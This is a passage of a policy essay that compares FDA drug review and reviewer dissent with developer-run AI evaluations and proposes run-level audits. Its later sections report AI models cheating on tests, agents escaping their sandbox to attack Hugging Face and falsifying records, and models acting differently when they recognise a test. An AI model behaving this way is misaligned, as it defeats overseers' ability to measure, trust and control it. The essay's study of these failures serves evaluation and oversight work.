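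His conclusion fits the arithmetic. A drug with no effect has about a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit in at least one of two trials. Averaging the two high-dose results gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a p-value of roughly 0.10. Biogen was right that the trials differed by more than one would usually expect, but that doesn't show which trial was wrong. If the drug worked equally well in both, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 18.

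Senior officials in the FDA's neuroscience office favored approval. In November 2020 the advisory committee voted almost unanimously against the drug, and members criticized the agency for being too close to the company. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, FDA reviewers then tried extensively to rebut the committee, citing data on two other experimental drugs that cleared amyloid. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval, and several advisers resigned in protest.

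Donanemab and lecanemab later slowed decline in large trials, but no further trial of aducanumab was completed. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, would pay for aducanumab only in clinical trials, few doctors prescribed it, and Biogen dropped it in 2024. Patients would have learned more from the additional trial Massie requested than they did from the approval.

### When leaders blocked what staff supported

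In 2025 and 2026, outsiders began to complain that political appointees were stopping drugs that the staff wanted to approve. The best documented case is Tzield, a type 1 diabetes drug that Sanofi wanted approved for people who had recently developed the full disease. The drug's main trial showed that it preserved some of patients' own insulin production, an effect that reviewers considered reasonably likely to help them.

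The FDA chose the application for the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, which promised decisions in one to two months, although neither Sanofi nor the reviewing division had asked for this. A council of senior officials voted on it three times. Each time Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting head of the drug center, objected that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, which included cancer and reactivation of the Epstein-Barr virus. In April 2026 she said she could not approve the drug, and the agency missed its deadline to hold an advisory committee meeting first.

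Høeg then left the FDA. Her successor, Michael Davis, described the dispute in a June FDA memo. He found that the reviewers and the specialists they consulted, including one group Høeg had asked to look into cancer, had unanimously supported approval. They had already addressed part of her concern by limiting the drug to children aged 8 to 17 and strengthening the warnings. Davis canceled plans for the meeting and told the team to go ahead. He noted that the director of the reviewing division had the authority to sign the decision, and that he could not discuss Høeg's reasoning in detail because she had left no written review.

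Other cases rest mainly on anonymous sources. According to BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*, Vinay Prasad, then head of the biologics center, reportedly had a hand in the first rejection of Capricor's deramiocel in July 2025. He also signed a letter refusing to review Moderna's flu vaccine, a decision the FDA reversed the following week. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* reports that in December 2025 he signaled opposition to bitopertin, a rare disease drug from Disc Medicine that the drug center was reviewing. The FDA rejected it two months later.

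FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said on television in May 2026 that every decision during his tenure had followed the review team's recommendation. That could be literally true and still misleading, because the FDA had not yet decided on Tzield then and reviewers may change their recommendation under pressure. "It can take a lot for someone to say no," a former FDA official told BioSpace about instructions from a boss's boss.

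The public can check such claims mainly when a director approves a drug against staff advice, because the FDA publishes the reviews in those cases but usually not when a director blocks a drug. The Tzield dispute came out in an official document only because the FDA changed course. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had shelved the voucher program and seemed to have stopped releasing its rejection letters.

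### Tudriqev

Replimune's melanoma drug Tudriqev, also called RP1, went through reversals in both directions. It is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into tumors. In the main trial, which had no control group, 140 patients whose cancer had worsened on drugs like nivolumab received the virus together with nivolumab.

At the first review in July 2025, the consensus at the FDA's biologics center favored approving Replimune's melanoma drug. Richard Pazdur, the agency's longtime cancer chief, objected, and Prasad deferred to him, according to BioSpace's *Top FDA cancer regulator intervened to reject Replimmune’s melanoma drug*. The FDA appointed a new team for the second review to "account for potential bias" in the first, as pharmaphorum's *FDA hands another rejection to Replimune's melanoma therapy* reported. It rejected the drug again in April 2026, which angered many melanoma doctors.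 Others thought the decision was defensible because the company had ignored repeated advice to change the trial, according to Allen (2026), in *FDA Blocked Melanoma Drug as Confusion Reigned Under Makary*.

Replimune resubmitted in June. The reviewers mainly wanted to know whether injecting the virus into some tumors also shrinks others elsewhere in the body. In the clinical team's memo, *BLA Second Resubmission Clinical Review*, Barnett and Lee (2026) pointed out that 53% of the patients whose cancer responded either had all their measured tumors injected or had no tumors to measure at the start.

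| Analysis | Responders | Patients | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 47 | 140 | 33.6% |
| FDA, patients with at least one tumor not injected | 22 | 91 | 24.2% |
| FDA, the same responders among all patients | 22 | 140 | 15.7% |

Barnett and Lee suspected that even 15.7% was too high. Some doctors had reinjected growing tumors after the disease had worsened, and responders had 115 biopsies or other invasive procedures on their tumors, some of which removed tissue before the next measurement.

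Whether 15.7% is impressive depends on how many of these patients would have responded to nivolumab alone. Supporters cited earlier studies in which 6% or 7% did. The chance of at least 22 responders among 140 patients is about one in 3,000 if the true rate is 7%, but about one in nine if it is 12%. The reviewers thought nobody knew the rate for patients like these, some of whom had milder disease than the patients in earlier studies. A control group would have supplied it. The company and many oncologists considered it unethical to give patients nivolumab alone after it had failed them, but a control group could have received another treatment, as in the company's current trial.

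On July 30, 2026, the advisory committee voted 10–3 that the results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". The clinical reviewers still recommended rejection, writing that an unmet medical need does not change the legal standard of evidence. Asha Das, who runs the biologics center's Office of Clinical Evaluation, overruled them, and the FDA's cancer center also recommended approval. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA files reveal lingering concerns, contrasting views behind Replimune melanoma nod*, Das and her deputy argued that even the most conservative estimate showed a meaningful advance for people with few options and that a randomized trial was already under way. The FDA granted accelerated approval on August 6.

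The decision was a reasonable medical risk, but the reviewers had the better legal argument. Accelerated approval allows uncertainty about whether shrinking tumors will help patients live longer, but it still requires substantial evidence that the drug shrinks them. This trial couldn't separate the virus's effect from nivolumab's.

The dispute is easy to overlook in the official summary. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Liang, 2026) states on its first page that the review committee recommends approval, and reports the clinical team's opposition three pages later.

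The randomized trial is due to finish in September 2030. It had enrolled about a third of its planned 400 patients by August, and recruiting the rest may be harder now that eligible patients can get the drug without risking assignment to the control group.

### Are dissenters usually right?

The cases of Chen, Mosholder, Graham and Massie, who all look right in hindsight, are a poor guide to how often dissenters are right, because people remember a dissent when the drug later fails. Suppose reviewers object to 100 approvals and are right about 20 of them. If journalists write about 10 of the 20 correct warnings and one of the 80 mistaken ones, 10 of the 11 dissents they cover will have been right.

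The 12 disputed approvals in MacGregor and colleagues' study are a fairer sample, since the researchers chose them without looking at what happened later. None of the 12 drugs appears to have left the American market for safety reasons. The blood cancer drug panobinostat left because its maker had not completed the required studies, and the gout drug lesinurad left for commercial reasons. Pertuzumab has become a standard treatment for breast cancer. In its main trial, patients who received the drug lived a median of 56.5 months, compared with 40.8 months for the control group.

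The dissenters may still have been right about the other drugs, because an ineffective drug can stay on sale for decades, and a warning that a dissenter helped to secure may have prevented the harm. Droxidopa, a drug for a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing, is still sold although its label says that nobody has established whether it works for longer than two weeks.

Graham's predictions offer another test. When he testified about Vioxx in November 2004, he named five other drugs whose safety worried him. The painkiller Bextra left the market in 2005 and the weight-loss drug Meridia in 2010, both over safety concerns. The cholesterol drug Crestor became one of the world's best-selling drugs, and a later trial of nearly 18,000 people found that it prevented heart attacks and strokes. The asthma drug Serevent and the acne drug Accutane, now sold as a generic, remain available with strong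 warnings. That is a good record for a safety scientist, but withdrawing every drug he named would have deprived patients of a useful one.

The same caution applies to the overruling of 2025 and 2026. Prasad's reported part in the first rejection of deramiocel looked like interference at the time. A year later, the advisory committee found the evidence from Capricor's larger trial insufficient, and the FDA rejected the drug again.

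### The case for letting directors overrule

When reviewers disagree, someone has to decide, and each reviewer usually judges only part of the case. A statistician can say that a trial failed to show a benefit, but whether patients with few options left should be allowed to take the risk is partly a question of values. Directors also see many applications, so they can notice when one division demands much more evidence than another.

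Reviewers may also be too cautious, because Congress and the press may ask who approved a drug that kills people, while the people a blocked drug would have saved are hard to identify and seldom complain. Directors are more exposed to pressure from patients, companies and politicians. That pressure can correct the reviewers' bias or replace it with a worse one in favor of approval.

The strongest objection to letting directors overrule staff is that their decisions can set a precedent for accepting weaker evidence, as eteplirsen's approval did for three similar drugs. Political pressure is another danger and is hard to detect from outside the agency. Requiring every director who overrules staff to sign a scientific explanation would make both problems easier to spot. Das wrote one for Tudriqev, so once the randomized trial's results are available, anyone will be able to compare her reasons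 with those of the reviewers she overruled.

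## Applying the model to AI evaluations run by developers

Companies that build AI models run most of the tests on them, much as drug companies run most drug trials. A *developer-run evaluation* measures what a model can do, such as writing software or finding security holes, or how it behaves, such as whether it deceives its users. When a developer releases a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models, it usually publishes a *system card* that describes the tests and their results. The developer writes the system card and chooses the analyses in it, as a drug company does with the clinical study report that European drug assessors work from.

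The counterpart of a patient's record is the *transcript*, the full record of what the model received, wrote and did during one test run. Developers keep the transcripts and generally publish only excerpts.

Outside bodies also test some models by agreement with the developer. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. Interviewed in *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), the policy researcher Connor Dunlop pointed out that such testing reverses the FDA's burden of proof, because the British institute had to find the risks in a model, whereas a sponsor has to show that its drug is safe.

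### Early proposals to borrow from the FDA

Dunlop had just co-written the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts. The report compared foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4, on which other companies build products) mainly with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommended that regulators examine the critical safety evidence directly and that developers prove their models are safe before release, with outside audits as part of the approval. It also listed the drawbacks, including the cost for small companies and the FDA's reliance on industry expertise.

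*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the American research group AI Now Institute, was more cautious. The institute thought FDA-style review suited finished applications better than foundation models, because nobody can list in advance all the harm a general-purpose model might do. It took no position on whether the United States needed a new agency. It observed that the FDA makes companies produce and document evidence that would not otherwise exist, and argued that similar documentation duties alone would be a large improvement for AI.

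Both reports treated the FDA's power to keep a product off the market as central to its influence. But an outsider can check an AI developer's evidence even if no one can block the model's release, so the parts of the drug system that concern evidence are worth considering separately.

| Part of the drug system | Nearest counterpart in AI | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan dated before unblinding | Company safety frameworks; fixed scoring rules at some testing groups | A dated plan for each test, filed with an outsider |
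| Patient-level data in standard files | Transcripts and scoring code | Routine delivery to a reviewer in an agreed format |
| Reviewers' reanalysis | Outsiders' own tests of the model | Rescoring of the developer's runs |
| Inspection of trial sites | Investigation after an incident | Routine checks of the test setup |
| Duty to report every study | Scores in the system card | A list of all runs, including discarded ones |
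| Signed reviews and recorded dissent | Reports by outside testers | The signed views of the company's own testers |

### Filing a plan before the test

Before an AI evaluation, someone has to choose the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the rule for runs that crash. Repeating a test may take hours rather than years, so a developer can try several versions and report the one it likes best. A company advertising a coding model wants a high score, but a company that has promised stronger safeguards for models above some level of danger may want a low one.

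Safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to handle normally. They generally don't specify how to score each test, and METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring method can matter.

METR gave Sol more than 100 software tasks that take people a few minutes to about a day. It then estimated Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that Sol completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

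The 2019 ICH guidance on estimands covers this kind of problem. Cheating is like an intercurrent event in a trial, because it happens after the run starts and changes what the result means. In the table below, an invented model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves 30 honestly, passes 40 by cheating and fails 30. To turn success rates into time horizons, I assumed that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by 40%. The last column gives METR's published results for Sol.

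| Cheating runs count as | Equivalent in a drug trial | Invented success rate | Invented time horizon | Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Composite strategy | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2.5 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Missing | Dropping patients who quit | 30 of 60 (50%) | 8 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Successes | Treatment policy strategy | 70 of 100 (70%) | 25 hours | Over 270 hours |

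The invented success rate roughly doubles between the top and bottom rows, but the time horizon grows tenfold. For Sol, the time horizon estimates differed by a factor of at least 24, partly because the higher ones are far longer than the tasks METR used.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours was the result of its planned analysis. That put Sol level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement, which a drug sponsor with one favorable p-value out of three would rarely do.

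Counting cheating runs as failures is a fair way to measure whether a model can do the assigned work. It is less suitable for measuring danger, because a model that breaks into its own scoring system has shown a skill that matters for safety. Discarding the cheating runs is the hardest choice to defend, since it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A plan filed in advance should therefore state the question the evaluation is meant to answer as well as the scoring rule.

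Even with a plan, someone has to decide which runs involved cheating. In a drug trial, doctors who don't know which treatment each patient received would judge the unclear cases. In an AI test, someone has to read the transcripts, preferably without knowing which model produced them or how each decision would affect the score.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This safety conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on the developer's own results after the independent measurement had failed.

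### Transcripts and scoring code in a standard format

To give an outside reviewer the kind of data the FDA receives, a developer would have to send its transcripts and a table with one row per run. The transcripts would correspond to SDTM, the standard for data as collected, and the table to ADaM, the standard for data ready to analyze. Each row would give the model version, task, attempt number, score, any sign of cheating, the reason for any exclusion and the transcript's ID. The developer would also send the code that produced the scores.

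With those files, a reviewer of the invented test could recount the 30 honest successes and read the 40 transcripts flagged for cheating. If she decided that ten of the 40 showed an unusual method and not cheating, the success rate would rise from 30% to 40% and the time horizon from 2.5 to about 4.6 hours.

Some of the groundwork exists. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, saves runs in a common log format. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge a test's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. But notes on the institute's website describe how to design report templates for outside evaluators as an open question. Standardizing drug data formats took decades, and AI tests vary more than drug trials do.

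Scoring code needs checking because it can be wrong even when nobody has cheated. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models change real software and automated checks decide whether the changes work. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding serious flaws in an older test, SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

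An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286, forming a view before seeing the automated analysis, and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

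Some checks rejected correct work because they required details missing from the instructions, while others were lax enough to pass incomplete work. If 30% of tasks were broken and every model failed all of them, no model could score above 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lax checks would explain some of those passes, and copying would explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' change histories.

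The audit probably missed some broken tasks, because nobody reviewed the 445 that the filter passed. It may also have been more thorough about finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. Lax checks were the problem the engineers named most often in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. The Tavneos search had a similar flaw, though in that case the company searched after learning that its trial had missed its endpoint.

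OpenAI could do this audit because another organization had published the tasks and the checks. Many safety evaluations are private, often for good reasons, such as preventing the spread of hacking methods. Nobody outside the developer can find a broken check in a private evaluation unless the developer shares the test.

### What investigators saw after the Hugging Face attack

The closest thing to an FDA inspection of an AI test followed an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators published separate accounts on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

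Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail.

| Record or resource | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the models' raw reasoning; OpenAI attested that they were unredacted |
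| Messages between agents | About 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of them fragments of files; about 63,000 were individual messages |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The main model involved | No access |
| OpenAI's computer systems | No direct access, but they could request data |
| OpenAI's own report | Not shown to them before publication |
| Earlier incidents, safeguards and OpenAI's planned fixes | Outside the agreed scope |

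The way OpenAI chose the transcripts mattered. It first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators eventually got a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. For this set, OpenAI took every run in the test whose transcript mentioned the main message board during the period. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

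That check is better than any Marciniak could offer for his 549 case report forms in RECORD. The investigators had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI, but on each return visit they reviewed data that led them to expand and revise their report significantly. If they had stopped after two days, with a sample the company had picked, their report would have been worse.

The investigation had a serious weakness that FDA reviewers may soon share. Many transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read them and choose excerpts, at a cost of about $400,000 in AI services. The investigators caught Sol making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Some transcripts also contained small entries that the agents had falsified, so reviewers can't assume that raw records are accurate.

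Routine inspections would happen before any accident. An inspector could check whether the test environment was really isolated, whether the model had the tools and budget described in the system card, and whether the tasks were possible. The cybersecurity test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets could not be broken into by the intended route. The investigators found that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

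### Accounting for every run

ChemoCentryx left its first analysis of its Tavneos trial out of its FDA application, and AI developers have many more chances to leave something out. Suppose a model passes each of 20 tasks half the time. If the developer runs the whole test ten times, the best run will score about 67% on average and the worst about 33%. The developer could truthfully report either score in its system card.

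Numbering each run when it starts would expose any that are missing from the reported results. The developer would give the reviewer the complete list, with a reason for each run it excluded from the results. A server crash is a good reason to exclude a run, if the developer also excludes crashed runs that were going well. The list should include runs on earlier versions of the model, because a developer could otherwise present the version that tested best as the only one.

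Large developers seem able to recheck their past evaluations, at least for runs they have kept. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic rechecked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A faulty setup had left the test environments connected to the internet. But Anthropic did the search itself, so outsiders have to trust both the count and the method, as they would with a sponsor that audited its own trial sites.

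### Who may publish a disagreement

An FDA reviewer signs an assessment that managers can't rewrite once it is final. System cards usually present the whole company's view, so if a tester thinks a result is unsafe to rely on, the public may never learn of it. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for developers includes protection for whistleblowers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That protection helps someone who is willing to report a colleague or an employer, but most FDA dissents are ordinary professional disagreements. Attaching a signed page from the lead tester to the evaluation would be closer to the FDA's practice.

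Outside testers can publicly disagree with developers, within limits. For the Sol evaluation, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. METR also acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR reported similar terms when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

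In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact non-public information, but it couldn't hide a redaction if the investigators considered the removed material important. The report begins with the investigators' statement that, except where marked, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The FDA could usefully include a similar statement about the blacked-out passages in its reviews. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of its emphasis and tone. Readers can't see those changes, a problem that publishing OpenAI's comments with the report would have solved.

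### What the European rules give reviewers

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against companies that make general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission doesn't evaluate every model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can step in when the information it has collected is insufficient, or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, one that could cause large-scale harm. The Commission is therefore in much the same position as the European Medicines Agency was before its pilot. It can demand more from a company, but it doesn't receive run-level data by default and may not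 know what to ask for.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model once it decides to evaluate it. This covers use of the model through a software interface, its *weights* (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for the same access as the company's employees, and it can make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The power over logging is important because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model on them.

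The regulation does not mention transcripts. Employees can read past transcripts, so employee-level access might include them, but a company could argue that the regulation grants access to a model and not to records of past tests. The Commission could avoid this dispute by naming transcripts and scoring code in the decision that opens an evaluation, since each decision has to specify the access required.

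Outside experts may do the testing for the Commission, which must consider any contract they had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may count against groups like METR, which often know the models best, because their confidentiality agreements are contracts.

The Code of Practice comes closer to giving evaluators the underlying records. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that signatories promise to give independent evaluators test sets, past evaluation results, and the model's chains of thought, which are the reasoning it writes before answering. They also promise not to store or analyze the evaluators' own test runs without permission. But past results could mean only scores, and an evaluator would need the transcripts to rescore the developer's runs. Signatories must keep detailed records of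 their safety work for at least ten years, so later investigators should have records to examine.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in late August, some of them about how developers use independent evaluators, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports as required. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The FDA similarly learned about Tavneos from a lawsuit.

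The Commission's authority over such incidents is also disputed. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some experts think the exemption covers the escapes. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official argued that the law can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market. The exemption matters for evaluations generally because most of the testing a reviewer would want to see happens before release.

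A more ambitious idea is *embedded evaluation*, in which outside evaluators work inside the company for an extended period with roughly the access of an employee. It would be like stationing an FDA inspector at a drug company. The AI Office plans a workshop on it in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* lists open questions, including whether evaluators should see internal logs and incident records, what they may publish, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay their findings.

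METR has also asked for investigators to be given access after serious incidents. Its requests, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, include complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. The August investigation provided only part of that access, since the main model was off limits.

The AI Office may be able to try something like an FDA review without waiting for embedded evaluators. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require documents and any further information it needs to check a developer's compliance. It could choose one safety evaluation from a recent system card, ask for the plan, the list of runs, the transcripts and the scoring code, and see whether its own staff can reproduce the published result.

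## Where the comparison between drugs and AI breaks down

The FDA's reviewers recalculate trial results as part of an approval system that can keep a drug off the market. In *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked whether such a system would suit frontier models. They concluded that the conditions for it might not exist yet but could develop.

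### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take a further step, such as selling it. The regulator can refuse approval and usually wants more proof than the company does, so the company tests more thoroughly than it would by choice. A drug company also expects to submit more drugs later, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

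The paper lists six conditions that make this approach work for drugs. Most of them amount to having a definable product, harms that tests can estimate, and a responsible firm that the regulator can find.

A drug is a molecule that stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. A developer can retrain an AI model in small ways after testing it, and customers can connect it to tools that let it do new things. Nobody has settled which of these changes produces a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review from November 2026, describes Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one model with different safeguards. METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A regulator could approve each combination of model and safeguards, much as the FDA approves a drug for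 particular uses, but customers would create many more combinations by adding their own tools.

Estimating harm is harder still. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and most of the side effects they worry about occur often enough in trials for statistical analysis. With AI, people can name a harm without knowing how likely it is, and there may be harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008. Those tests didn't include a fall in house prices as severe as the one that followed. OpenAI conceded a similar point in December 2026, when it wrote that it wants models to behave well "across far more situations than we can ever test", as quoted in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. The company's fixed tests cover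 known risks, and its more aggressive audits can't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

The third condition held up better than one might expect, at least in the United States. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreigner. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, and the public got Fable 5 back on June 30 (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). So the US government can find and stop an American company that runs its own models. It could not have recalled a model whose weights were already on thousands of other people's computers, and it has less power over foreign developers. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test every frontier model, including foreign ones. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI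 from breaking the world* pointed out that he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part.

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles. The other, perhaps more important, is that AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulation depends on.

Carpenter and Ezell would keep the lighter parts of the drug system and learn from them. Regulators can require developers to register models, report test results and disclose incidents without the power to block a release. American drug regulation began that way, since the 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs already on sale but not block new ones. Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning gradually works badly if the worst harm comes early and can't be undone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that responds to them, is more favorable to approval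 regulation but also recommends preparatory steps first.

### Prompts chosen by the tester

Patients in a drug trial have the disease the drug is meant to treat, though they are not a random sample of people who have it. In an AI test, someone writes or picks the prompts, which may be quite unlike what users will ask. The confidence interval around the result describes only what would happen with more prompts of the same kind.

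Suppose a developer tests a coding model on 1,000 tasks, 500 of which involve deleting files. The model deletes something it shouldn't in 40 of those 500 and makes no such mistake in the rest, so the reported error rate is 4%. The error rate in real use would be 0.08% if deletion tasks made up 1% of the work, and 7.2% if they made up 90%. Running every task 100 more times would narrow the margin of error around 4%, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to either of those rates.

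A reviewer whose data had one row per run could fix this problem by weighting the two kinds of task according to real use, if the developer also supplied usage figures. But she could not correct for a kind of task that the tester never thought to include.

### Models that recognize a test

Knowing they are in a drug trial can change how people feel or how faithfully they take their tablets. Comparison with a placebo group accounts for most of this, because the effect is about equal in both groups. Patients also can't choose to improve their liver function because a researcher is measuring it. Tests of AI models, however, often measure behavior, which a model could change if it recognized the test. Models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*.

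*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three American companies beat its predecessors. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months.

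Recognizing a test matters for safety only if the model then acts differently. In 2025, Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure whether this happens. OpenAI's model o3 writes out its reasoning before it acts. The researchers removed passages of that reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, or inserted such passages, and counted how often it then took covert actions, such as hiding information it should have reported. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results, which the table shows with three newer measurements.

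| Model | What the researchers changed or compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Removed reasoning about being tested | Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% |
| o3 | Inserted reasoning about being tested | Covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Added the same line | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
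| Six OpenAI models | Compared a test with similar real coding sessions | Models heeded warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test |

The Fable figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which describes the work as very tentative. It took a couple of days and used only the wording change that had looked most telling in earlier tests, so the figures may overstate the effect.

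In the OpenAI result, unlike the rest, the models behaved worse in the test than in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models said they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 23% of real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, so the size of the gap between test and real behavior is uncertain. Still, a reviewer can't correct for the error by lowering every developer's safety score by a few points, because tests may understate safety as well as overstate it.

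Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe the evidence as mixed. They cite a study of open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) that behaved almost the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The difference may be due to the kind of model, since the larger effects come mostly from the companies' most advanced ones.

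Transcripts aren't enough to tell whether a model recognized a test, because it may do so without writing that down. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal states of all six open-weight models they studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. But another model that checked the written answers for signs of awareness flagged at most 6.1% of any model's output. That share depends on the scoring scale. When the researchers rescored answers from two of the models on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 3, the share flagged rose to between 57% and 67%.

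Anthropic also examines its models' internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company offered little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

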